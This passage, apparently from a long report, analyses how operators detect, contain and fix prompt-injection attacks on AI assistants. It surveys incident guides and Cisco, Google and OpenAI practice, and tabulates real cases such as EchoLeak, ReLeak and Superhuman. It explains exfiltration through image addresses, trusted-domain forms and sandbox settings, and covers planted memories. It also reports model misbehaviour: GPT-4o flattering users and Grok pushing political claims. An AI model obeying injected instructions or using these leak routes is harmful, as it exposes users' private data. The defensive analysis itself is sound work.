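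Several surveys cover how engineers change their prompts, but none supports a sound estimate. The most quoted come from Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm. For *The 2025 AI Engineering Report*, Yaron (2025) surveyed 500 people, including conference attendees and livestream viewers. Seventy per cent updated their prompts at least monthly and 10% did so daily, yet 31% had no structured tool for managing them.

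Amplify repeated the survey in May and June 2026 with two software companies, Notion and Vercel. Notion reports that there were 1,053 responses and that 80% of respondents adapt a model's behaviour by prompting. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports that 61% had built or were building their own prompt management, 12% had bought it or were buying it, 8% had built their own and were considering buying, and 19% had none. To evaluate outputs, 61% relied on manual review or "vibe checks", 36% used unit or integration tests, and 15% did red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses). Eleven per cent had no formal process.

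These respondents chose to answer a survey about AI engineering, and about 68% worked at organisations with fewer than 100 people. Prompt management could mean anything from a full registry to a shared text file, so the 61% may include many teams that can't roll back. The fall from 31% to 19% doesn't show a trend, because the two surveys asked different questions of different people. Still, the figures suggest that even among enthusiasts, informal checking is more common than automated testing.

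Academic surveys have no commercial sponsor but are smaller. Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues surveyed 74 software professionals and found that only 11% regularly reused prompts (*Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts*, 2025), but these were prompts for programming help, not the instructions of a live product. Liang, Yang and colleagues studied prompts inside products (*Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, 2025). They interviewed 16 developers, watched 8 at work and surveyed 50, then listed 50 things a developer needs to know when changing such a prompt. None of the 72 tools they checked supported 16 of those needs. Even where tools existed, most developers found the answers by hand.

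*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) searched 157 AI agent projects for test files, which avoids relying on what engineers report. Conventional tests appeared in 137 projects (87.3%), but only 8 (5.1%) had files for testing prompt injection, jailbreaks or similar attacks. Some of the others may sensibly keep their attack texts private. Still, a team without such tests has no quick way to check that its next edit hasn't broken an injection fix.

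### What the archives leave out

An operator who has blocked the forwarding attack has good reason to keep the new wording private, because publishing it would help attackers get around it. The edit stays in the registry, where outside researchers can't count it. Security edits are also hard to recognise in public archives. Tafreshipour and colleagues sorted the 62 detailed commit messages into seven purposes, such as improving a specific task or handling hallucinations, and none was security. Some of the edits may still have been security fixes, since a developer could describe one as an improvement to the task or not describe it at all.

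There are occasional exceptions. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces dated edits to the prompt of xAI's Grok from one week of July 2025, including an addition on 12 July and a deletion on 15 July. The paper presents them as rapid responses to behaviour that clashed with the company's goals or users' preferences. Even this history covers only the prompt, and an operator can move a rule out of the prompt. *Harness Engineering* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The GPT-5.2 prompt had an explicit rule against committing code, and the GPT-5.5 prompt has none, because a setting in the software now governs commits. Someone comparing only the two prompts would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had dropped the control.

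Archives also can't show whether an edit changed what the model did. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to test this by running old and new prompts from the 101 projects that had documented their changes. They could run only seven, because many projects had no tests for the parts that used a model and many prompts had gaps that only a live user or database could fill. In four, the model's answers changed as the developer intended. In two, the answers stayed the same despite substantial edits, such as adding worked examples. In the last, the model added content that the developer had not requested.

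## How an emergency fix is shipped

Cisco, Google and OpenAI have described how they build, check and release a fix when they learn of a new prompt injection, but none of them publishes an attack success rate before and after a particular fix. Their accounts are therefore good evidence of how operators work, but they don't show much about whether the fixes succeed.

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) and the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) cover steps that the companies leave out. The Coalition is an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open. Both guides are written for security teams and collect practitioners' advice without testing it.

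These sources suggest a rough order of work. The operator confirms the report, limits the damage, adds a filter rule, edits the prompt, changes the surrounding code and, if it controls the model, retrains it. The early steps are quick and crude, and give the operator time to complete the later ones. An operator with enough staff will do several at once.

### Confirming the report

Suppose an employee who uses the mail assistant finds a message in their sent folder that they never wrote, forwarding three private emails to a stranger. This could be the forwarding attack, but a thief with the employee's password could also have sent it. The Coalition for Secure AI's triage list starts with whether a security incident has happened, then covers which components it involves, whose data it exposed and how urgent it is.

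To answer these questions, the investigator needs records that the application made before anyone suspected a problem. These include the prompt and model versions, the text of the email, every tool call and the model's raw output. The raw output has to be saved because the model may respond differently to the same input next time. Microsoft's *Detecting and analyzing prompt abuse in AI tools* (2026) warns that an attack written in ordinary language can leave no obvious trace, so attempts go unnoticed without proper logs. In June 2026 Microsoft followed this with a playbook for reconstructing events in its Copilot assistant, as TechInformed reported in *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*. Such logs contain employees' private mail, and OWASP notes the privacy concern, but an operator that deletes them after a day can't establish a week later what the assistant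 read.

The engineer then tries to reproduce the attack by repeatedly feeding the suspect email to a copy of the assistant with an invented mailbox, because a single try proves little. If the email causes a leak in 12 of 200 tries, the engineer has confirmed the attack and has a baseline for judging the fix. If it never causes a leak, the attack may still be real, because the original conversation could have contained something the copy lacks.

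Google's teams reproduce each newly discovered attack, check it for duplicates, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Google learns of these attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public disclosures.

Not every confirmed injection is an emergency, and OWASP advises employers to teach staff that some don't need escalating. For example, an email that makes the assistant write its summary in capital letters does no harm by itself. But it shows that the model will follow instructions in a stranger's email, so the engineer should check whether similar wording can also make it send mail.

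### Limiting the damage

Microsoft advises stopping the harm first in an AI incident and investigating in parallel. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment. The two conflict only where a containment measure destroys evidence. Switching off the sending tool destroys none, so the operator can do it at once. Clearing the assistant's memory or deleting the attacker's email does destroy evidence, so the operator should copy them first.

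The right measure depends partly on how the malicious text got in, and a sample playbook from the Coalition for Secure AI varies the response accordingly. If a user typed the text, the operator suspends that session and a person reviews it. If the text came from a retrieved document, the operator filters or removes the document. If it is in the agent's own configuration, the operator takes the agent offline. In each case, the playbook ends with alerting the security team and logging the incident, and only the wider framework covers repair and retesting. The playbook's detection step scans for known attack templates, so it might miss an attack in new wording.

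The choice of fix also depends on how the data got out. In the forwarding attack, the data left through the sending tool. Disabling that tool stops every version of the attack that needs it, regardless of wording, but employees then have to send their own replies.

Images are a less obvious way for data to leak. Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple formatting language that represents an image by its web address. An injected instruction can tell the model to include an image whose address ends with text from the employee's private mail. When the application displays the answer, it requests the image and so sends the text to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't have to click anything, and the assistant doesn't need a tool for sending data. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google stops its assistant from displaying images from outside addresses and removes suspicious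 links, which addresses flaws like EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft (2025) also uses deterministic rules to block known ways of stealing data. These rules give the same result every time because they don't depend on a model's judgement, but they block only the methods that someone has thought of.

Cutting off a data source is harder to get right. If the operator hides all mail from the attacker's address, the attacker can write from another one. Hiding all mail from outside the company stops the attack, but it also removes much of the assistant's usefulness. For simple chatbots, the Coalition for Secure AI also suggests lowering the model's temperature. This would help if the model follows the attacker's instructions only occasionally, but it makes the attack more reliable if following them is the model's most likely response.

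The operator has to decide before an incident who has the authority to do all this, because an engineer who finds the leak at night may not know whether they are allowed to switch off a feature that customers pay for. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example, an incident commander is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, engineers carry it out, and the legal team gives advice. Microsoft says the commander need not be the strongest technical expert in the room.

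The operator can also warn users. OWASP suggests temporary rules, such as not pasting the assistant's output into critical work. Warning the mail assistant's users is still worthwhile after the sending tool is off, because an injected email could put a false payment request into a summary.

### From a filter rule to a retrained model

Operators rarely publish how long each measure takes. Apart from Cisco's figure of days to weeks for retraining a filter, the speeds in this table are estimates based on how each change reaches the mail assistant.

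| Measure | Speed | What it stops | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a tool | Minutes, if a switch exists | Every attack that needs the tool | Employees lose the feature |
| Cut off a data source | Minutes | Attacks from that source | Genuine material disappears too |
| Stop loading outside images | Minutes as a setting, longer as a code change | Leaks through image addresses | Answers lose genuine pictures |
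| Add a filter rule | Hours, with a check on stored mail | Emails that match the pattern | Some genuine mail also matches |
| Edit the prompt | About a minute to release, hours to test | Many wordings, none reliably | Any summary may change |
| Change the code | Days | Whatever the new rule forbids | Lost features and new bugs |
| Retrain a filter's model | Days to weeks | Known attacks and some variants | Unexpected blocking |
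| Retrain the main model | On the provider's schedule | Known attacks and some variants, in every product that uses the model | Changes in unrelated behaviour |

A filter rule is usually a text pattern. Google can add "point fixes", as Gavish calls them, by changing a setting in a central policy engine. One such fix takes down text that matches a regular expression (a compact description of a character pattern). Gavish reports that changing the setting is faster than refreshing a model. The same engine controls which tools the assistant may use in sequence, so an operator with a similar system could forbid sending mail straight after reading a stranger's message. Tool rules stay effective longer than wording rules because an attacker can rephrase the email but still needs the assistant to send something.

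Prompt edits are quick to release, but it is hard to know how broad their effects are. The most specific edits name the attack. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses such edits while searching for injections already hidden in the emails, files and web pages that an agent can read. The program sends the agent ordinary-looking requests, monitors what the agent retrieves and how it behaves, and revises the requests to reach more material. When it finds an injection, a language model picks a temporary fix, which may be to add the malicious instruction to a blacklist in the system prompt, restrict the tool that fetched it or isolate the source. The search then continues with the fix in place so that the program doesn't keep finding the same easy injection.

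He and colleagues state that these fixes are "not intended as permanent defenses". An operator could use them in the same way after an incident, by blocking the known email and then searching the other mailboxes for more. A blacklist is a poor permanent fix because if the prompt tells the model to ignore requests to forward mail to one address, the attacker can register another.

The PI-Hunter results also suggest that an operator shouldn't stop searching once a filter is running. On AgentDojo, a standard test environment for agents, PI-Hunter recovered 49% of the planted instructions with no defence in place and 19% behind a filter called PIGuard. A simpler search behind the same filter recovered none, so an operator who used only that search would have wrongly concluded that the mailbox was clean. An instruction counts as recovered if the program identified it exactly, whether or not the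 agent obeyed it.

Code changes take longer but can set limits that don't depend on the model. In May 2026 Anthropic recommended a hard boundary around what an agent can reach. If a password never enters the agent's working environment, an injection can't make the agent leak it. Restricting the mail assistant to the conversation it is answering protects other conversations in the same way.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that the operator try to reproduce the attack again, restore the service in phases, and watch it more closely than usual before switching the sending tool back on. The operator should also record why each temporary measure exists, so that nobody removes it too early or keeps it for years.

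### Cisco's system for updating filters

Cisco sells filters that screen the inputs and outputs of other companies' models. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers can get past any filter under some conditions, so they focus on updating filters quickly, much as antivirus companies do.

Every night, a program collects the past day's research papers, security blogs, vulnerability databases and reports from threat intelligence firms. It removes duplicates and scores each item automatically. Items above a threshold go to a human analyst, and the rest go into an archive. The score is

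P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority that Cisco gives the attack technique, M the priority of the models or applications it affects, S the credibility of the source, and E the ease of implementation. Dividing by 3, the sum of the weights, keeps the result between 0 and 5. Suppose the forwarding attack appears on a security company's blog. Indirect injection is a high-priority technique, so T is 5. The affected models are popular, so M is 4. The source is fairly credible, so S is 3, and the attack is easy to implement, so E is 4. The weighted sum is 5 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 12, so P is 12/3 = 4.0.

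Swanda and colleagues describe the technique as the main factor, but source credibility has the same weight. A very easy email attack from an unknown blogger (T = 5, M = 4, S = 1, E = 5) scores 3.5, while a harder attack with a less important technique, published by a trusted firm (T = 4, M = 4, S = 5, E = 2), scores 4.0. Research papers also get a low credibility score because reviewers haven't checked them and the attacks are sometimes theoretical. This keeps the analysts' queue short, at the risk of archiving a real attack because of who reported it. E covers how easily an attacker can carry out the attack, but also whether a text pattern could catch it and whether data exists for training a filter, so a high score can mean that the threat is serious or that the defence is convenient.

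For each item that an analyst opens, a language model can draft a report with a summary, an example of the attack and possible defences, which the analyst then corrects. If the attack has a recognisable form, someone writes a rule in YARA, a language that security teams originally used to identify malware. A YARA rule combines text patterns with logical conditions. One for the forwarding email might require an address, a phrase such as "forward all messages" and a mention of an assistant in the same email. Cisco treats these rules as a stopgap while it trains a model that can recognise reworded versions. Another program generates the training examples by applying the new technique to a stored list of harmful requests, so Cisco doesn't have to wait for real attacks.

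A new rule passes through three environments. In the first, Cisco runs it over all the prompts in its database and compares the results with those of the old rules, which shows whether the new rule flags thousands of ordinary messages. In the second, Cisco runs the complete filter, including the new rule, over a large set of prompts. This is fairly quick because the filter's other parts haven't changed, so the system can reuse their stored scores. In the third, Cisco releases the rule gradually to customers.

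The stored prompts include customers' real traffic only where the customers allow it. Unless the database contains the IT department's newsletter or something like it, the test wouldn't reveal that a rule for the mail assistant blocks that newsletter. The test is better at finding false alarms than missed attacks, since the stored prompts can't include wording that attackers haven't invented yet. How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on how rare real attacks are.

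Replacing the machine-learning part of the filter is riskier, because a retrained model can start blocking messages that the old one let through. Cisco takes several days to several weeks to do this. After tests on stored prompts, the new filter runs in shadow mode, where it examines live traffic alongside the old filter but its verdicts don't affect customers. Engineers compare the two on false alarms, missed attacks and the overall share of messages flagged, then move customers over gradually. If the new model makes a systematic mistake, they can correct it with another YARA rule.

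Cisco never edits a released filter. It installs each new version alongside the old ones, so it can roll back by sending traffic to an earlier one that is still running. Swanda and colleagues want to avoid failures in which security vendors' own updates disrupt their customers, and they cite a 2024 CrowdStrike update as an example.

The paper concludes that use in production "has validated the platform's effectiveness", but it gives no attack success rates and no measured time from discovery to release. The nightly collection also finds only published attacks. If the mail assistant is the first target of a new attack, Cisco would learn of it only from customer data, its own research or a report from the operator.

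### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

OpenAI runs both the product and the model, so it can retrain the model as part of a fix. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update to the Atlas browser's agent, which can read web pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI released the update after its own automated attacker found a new class of injections.

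The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, so it learns from which of its attacks succeed. While planning an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the browser agent would produce in response. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before settling on a final version. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do.

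In OpenAI's example, the attacker puts a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. According to OpenAI, the attacker can also steer the agent through harmful tasks that take tens or even hundreds of steps.

Once the attacker finds a class of attack that works, OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against it, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed. The December 2025 update shipped a newly trained model to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to find where to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards around the model. If outside attackers start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through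 the same process.

This is the most complete account of a fix to the model itself, but the fix is hard to judge because OpenAI doesn't report how often the resignation attack worked before or after training, how long the work took, or whether the new model became worse at ordinary tasks. OpenAI says the loop shows "early promise" and doesn't expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved. The example also isn't quite an emergency, because OpenAI found the attack itself and could choose when to release the update, whereas the mail assistant's operator learned of its attack from a message that had already gone out.

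OpenAI's later work on GPT-Red, the automated attacker it used to harden GPT-5.6, continues this line of work. OpenAI also advises Atlas users to stay logged out of sites when a task doesn't require logging in, to check confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to review their email and do whatever is needed. This advice would be unnecessary if training had made the agent reliable.

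### What Google, Microsoft and Anthropic report

Gavish describes a similar loop for Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs. After cataloguing a new attack, Google uses a language-model system called Simula to generate variants. It trains its filters on some of these and holds others back to test whether the filters have learned more than the original examples. It also rewrites the instructions for its language-model defences and trains its Gemini model to ignore commands in data.

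Google measures an individual defence by simulating attacks on its products with the defence switched on and then off. Outsiders would need the results to judge the defence, but Google doesn't publish them. Gavish reports that training Gemini has reduced the success rate of attacks but doesn't give the rate. The only figure in the post is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, which doesn't measure protection. Reporting on Google's earlier work, SecurityWeek described defences built into the model as partial and probably temporary, because advanced attackers adapt.

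Microsoft's recent accounts give more attention to agents' tools. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard, and explains how to detect, contain and prevent it with Microsoft's security products. In this kind of attack, the malicious text can come from the tool itself, in which case switching off the tool removes both the source of the instructions and one way of acting on them.

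PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported that Anthropic has trained its Claude models on simulated web pages containing injections and added classifiers. Anthropic publishes more numbers than the others. The same May 2026 account that recommends boundaries gives Claude Opus 4.7 an attack success rate of about 0.1% on single attempts, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. That rate is low, but it measures one model's resistance at one time, so an operator can't use it to judge whether a particular fix worked. At that rate, an attacker making a hundred independent attempts would also have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

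### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback works well when a new release caused the problem or an intruder altered the live prompt, because the earlier version is sound. OWASP therefore lists returning to a known-good version as a remedy for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts a model or another component before the operator uses it. But a prompt injection usually exploits a weakness that was there from the beginning, so the operator has no known-good version to return to.

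When the mail assistant's operator moved the label back from version 15 to version 14, the summaries included the missing requests again, but the prompt lost its warning about instructions in emails. The attacker doesn't need to send another email, because the first one is still in the inbox. If the employee asks again what came in this morning, the assistant will read that email without the warning.

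A rollback can also cancel the other emergency measures. If the application takes its list of tools from the live prompt version and the operator removed the sending tool in version 15, returning to version 14 would restore that tool. An emergency switch should therefore be in code outside the prompt, so that it blocks outgoing mail whichever version is live.

The alternative is to roll forward by releasing a corrected version. Version 16 could instruct the model to tell the employee about any requests in an email but never to carry them out. This keeps the protection and should bring the missing requests back into the summaries. Writing and testing it might take an afternoon. In the meantime, the operator could leave version 15 live and warn employees that summaries may miss requests, or return to version 14 with the sending tool and outside images switched off. The second option is usually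 safer, because the sentence in version 15 only made the attack less likely to work. Switching off the tool and images blocks the known ways for data to leave even if the model obeys the attacker, though a malicious email could still distort a summary.

The same choice arises with filters. If Cisco withdrew a whole filter version because its new model blocked too much mail, it would also lose any new YARA rules in that version. Because the rules and the model are separate components, it could instead release a version with the old model and the new rules.

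Neither a rollback nor a new version recovers the three private emails that the assistant forwarded. The operator still has to treat them as public, and any password in them must be changed. The people named in the emails may need to know, and the law may set a deadline for telling them or a regulator. The Coalition for Secure AI points to the European Union's data protection law and to breach-notification laws in all 50 US states.

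Planted memories are harder to notice. Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to the model's input in later conversations. In February 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* reported that companies had been hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button gave the person's assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

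Suppose the mail assistant keeps such notes, and the attacker's email also told it to remember that the finance department has pre-approved invoices from a certain supplier. The operator releases version 16, deletes the email and closes the case. The next month, an invoice arrives in that supplier's name, and the assistant tells the employee that it's already approved. Version 16 forbids the model to follow instructions in emails, but this text now reaches the model as one of the assistant's own notes.

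For this situation, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends isolating the suspicious memories, comparing them with earlier harmless ones, and deleting or relabelling the bad entries. The operator could also restore everyone's notes from a backup made before the attack, but would lose the genuine notes saved since then. It would also need to know when the first malicious email arrived, which may be weeks before the first reported one.

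Natanzi and Tang recommend logging every tool call and the source of each piece of the model's input. The operator can then find each conversation in which the assistant read the malicious email and check the notes the assistant saved there. Without this log, the operator may have to clear the notes of every employee who received the email.

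## Incidents and what happened to their fixes

Two kinds of incident have become public in enough detail to follow from start to finish: releases of a bad prompt or model, and injection flaws found by researchers. Operators usually withdrew a bad release within days, sometimes within hours. Vendors took weeks or months to fix most of the injection flaws, and researchers bypassed several of the fixes.

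### Prompts and models that operators had to withdraw

The cases in this table are the best public record of operators urgently changing or securing live prompts, though none involved prompt injection.

| Incident | What went wrong | How long it lasted | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | A prompt line told Grok to ignore certain criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump | Until users spotted it | Removed the line |
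| GPT-4o, April 2025 | An updated model flattered its users | About five days | Edited the prompt, then restored the old model |
| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorised prompt edit made Grok push a political topic | Over by the next day | Began publishing its prompts on GitHub |
| Grok, July 2025 | A code update revived old instructions | 16 hours | Switched the bot off and removed the old code |
| Lilli, March 2026 | Outsiders could rewrite the stored prompts | Unknown | Closed the entry points a day after the report |
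| Claude Code, April 2026 | A length limit in the prompt made coding worse | Four days | Removed the line |

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025, users reading its public system prompt found a line telling it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, Fortune (2025) reported. He said that xAI reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should". That system caught the bad edit only after it had gone live, and it relied on users to find it.

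Three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok had been making claims about violence against white people in South Africa, according to The Decoder (2025). xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub and promised measures to stop employees from changing them without authorisation.

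The July incident had a different cause. Late on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of Grok, which put deprecated instructions back into the model's input. Grok began praising Hitler, and xAI disabled it after 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. Engineers noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July and, by experimenting with the instructions, traced the answers to three lines. These told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people, to match the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

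The second and third lines made Grok take its lead from whatever strangers had already written in a thread, including hate speech. As in prompt injection, strangers' text steered the model, but here the operator's own wording caused it. Controls on who may edit the prompt don't necessarily prevent this, because the old lines came back through the code that assembles the model's input. Checking the hash of the approved prompt might not have caught them either, if they entered after the check. xAI removed the deprecated code but was still editing the prompt a week later.

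OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows why an operator might edit the prompt first even when the fault is in the model. The updated model, released in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several training changes probably combined to cause this. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

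Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the old model. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It published no measurement of how much the prompt change helped in the meantime.

OpenAI tested the update before release, but the results were misleading. The offline evaluations looked good. A limited trial should have caught the fault, but the users in it seemed to like the model, perhaps because it flattered them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

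Outsiders had trouble working out the cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have tricked the updated ChatGPT into revealing its system prompt, compared it with the prompt after the rollback and pointed to changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt as an emergency measure, so some of the differences may have been part of the fix rather than the cause.

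Because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, Anthropic released it on 16 April 2026 with a new line in the prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. While investigating user complaints about Claude Code, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line in its 20 April release.

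The complaints were hard to explain because two earlier changes had also lowered quality. On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, a change it reversed on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any conversation that had once sat idle for over an hour. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline. According to InfoQ (2026), staff had trouble seeing the problem because they used different builds from the public. Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 session files and found Claude doing less research before it edited code. InfoQ says the symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, though the company didn't confirm every claim.

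The 3% is worrying for anyone adding a security line to a prompt, because a single reasonable sentence passed weeks of tests and still made the product worse. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to release riskier changes gradually. It doesn't say whether an urgent security fix would have to wait for these steps.

### Lilli's writable prompts

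The prompts of Lilli, the assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff, were open to outsiders. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, used an AI agent to attack it. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that 22 of Lilli's 200 or more documented endpoints (addresses where programs can send requests) needed no login. One of them saved users' searches to a database. It handled the search terms safely but inserted the names of the data fields directly into the database command, so the agent could add its own commands. This is SQL injection, an old weakness usually prevented with parameterised queries.

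The same database held Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall says that a single request could have rewritten them. It also says that it only verified the flaws, and it doesn't report changing any prompt.

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March and verified that McKinsey had closed every unprotected endpoint by the next day. McKinsey (2026) said that it fixed the issue within hours of confirming it, and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

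Some of CodeWall's claims are open to doubt. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, finds the flaw credible but says CodeWall mixes up what its agent could have reached, what it read and what it copied. For instance, CodeWall gave no screenshots or other proof for its claim that 46.5 million chat messages were accessible. Kiledjian also rejects CodeWall's statement that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", because a database may well log such edits. However, CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team read and amended the post before publication, which, if true, gave McKinsey a chance to object.

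McKinsey's statement covers only access to client data, so it doesn't address whether anyone had altered a prompt before CodeWall arrived. Lilli had been in use for more than two years by then. If McKinsey had kept approved copies of the prompts outside that database, it could have checked by comparing them with the live ones.

### How injection flaws become public

Users noticed Grok's behaviour and ChatGPT's flattery, but victims of a successful prompt injection usually don't notice it. Nearly all the public cases therefore come from researchers who found a working attack, reported it to the vendor and later published it. Researchers have little to publish when an attack fails, and hardly anyone writes about a fix that held, so the eleven cases in the table below can't show what share of fixes fail.

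Many of the publishers also have a commercial motive to dramatise their findings, though this doesn't make a working demonstration any less real. Radware, Cato and Check Point sell security products, and Brave makes a browser that competes with Perplexity's.

It is also unclear from these cases how many people have had data stolen this way. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Radware had found no evidence that anyone had exploited ShadowLeak, the company's attack on ChatGPT. But the attack sent data out from OpenAI's servers, so a victim's employer would have seen no suspicious traffic on its own network.

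| Case and product | Reported | What the attack reached | Time to fix | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Data that Copilot could read | Nearly five months | Researchers used other routes in 2026 |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | Gmail | About seven weeks | Radware reported a bypass on 26 September |
| Comet, Perplexity's browser | 25 July 2025 | Email address and login code | Two days for the first fix | First fix failed a retest; a later one passed, then proved incomplete |
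| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT | 26 September 2025 | Connected accounts and saved memories | 81 days | Radware's timeline ends at the fix |
| CoSnitch, Microsoft Copilot | December 2025 | Copilot's memory | About eight months | Users had to clear planted memories by hand |
| Superhuman, a mail application | Public in January 2026 | Dozens of private emails | Fixed by publication | No bypass among these cases |
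| ChatMate, Microsoft 365 Copilot | February 2026 | Documents and meeting summaries | About two months | No bypass among these cases |
| Cloudy Day, Claude | Public in March 2026 | Past conversations | One flaw of three fixed by publication | Other fixes under way |
| Encrypted instructions, Grok | June 2026 | Chats and personal data | Still open in August | |
| Manus, an AI agent | Public in autumn 2026 | Code execution on the agent's server | Fixed by publication | Reported as no longer exploitable |
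| ReLeak, Microsoft Copilot | Public in December 2026 | Mailbox contents | Last fix in mid-November | |

### Blocking one way out

EchoLeak needed no click from its victim. When the victim asked Copilot for help, Copilot read an email containing hidden instructions and put private data in the address of an image, which leaked the data when the browser loaded the image. Willison noted in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that this was an extended version of a trick that had already appeared in a dozen products.

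Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft reportedly had a hotfix ready by April but delayed it when its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. Repairing related flaws together is sensible, but Copilot's users stayed exposed in the meantime. Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers in May, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* adds that customers had to do nothing. The flaw still received a CVE record.

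Microsoft also adopted a content security policy, a list that tells the browser which sites it may load images from. In December 2026 the security firm Cato disclosed three attacks, collectively called ReLeak, that avoid the browser altogether. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes them:

- Copilot gets Teams, Microsoft's chat service, to fetch the image, and the browser's list doesn't apply there.
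- Copilot writes the link into a document and saves it to OneDrive or SharePoint, where a background service that inspects new files visits the link.
- Copilot runs code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment whose settings send traffic through an intermediary. The attacker's instructions tell it to delete those settings, and it then connects directly to the internet.

The browser rule seems to have worked, since Cato had to find other programs to carry the data. But it did not address the first half of the attack, in which Copilot follows instructions in a stranger's email. Copilot refused Cato's instruction when it came as a direct command, but followed it when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. Microsoft fixed all three between mid-September and mid-November, and Cato found no evidence that anyone had used them in real attacks.

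Lists of trusted sites have a further weakness because strangers can use those sites too. Superhuman's assistant suffered almost exactly the forwarding attack. When asked to summarise recent mail, it obeyed an injected email and sent the contents of dozens of others, some of them financial, legal or medical, to an attacker's Google Form. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, attributes the leak to a policy that let the application load images from Google's document site. That site also hosts Google Forms, which saves data included in a requested URL. Willison credits the company with treating the report as a high priority and fixing the problem.

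Claude had a similar gap. Its code sandbox could contact no outside servers except Anthropic's. The security firm Oasis showed that an injected prompt containing the attacker's Anthropic key could make Claude search the victim's past conversations and upload the results to the attacker's Anthropic account. Both products allowed traffic to a trusted company's servers without checking whose account would receive the data.

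Oasis combined this with two other flaws and called the chain Cloudy Day. One let an attacker hide instructions in a link that opens Claude with the prompt already filled in. The other let the attacker disguise a harmful link as one belonging to Anthropic. When TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai* appeared, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-prompt flaw and was still working on the other two. That fix broke the chain as Oasis built it, but an attacker who found another way to inject instructions could still have used the upload route until Anthropic closed it.

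### How ZombieAgent got past a rule about links
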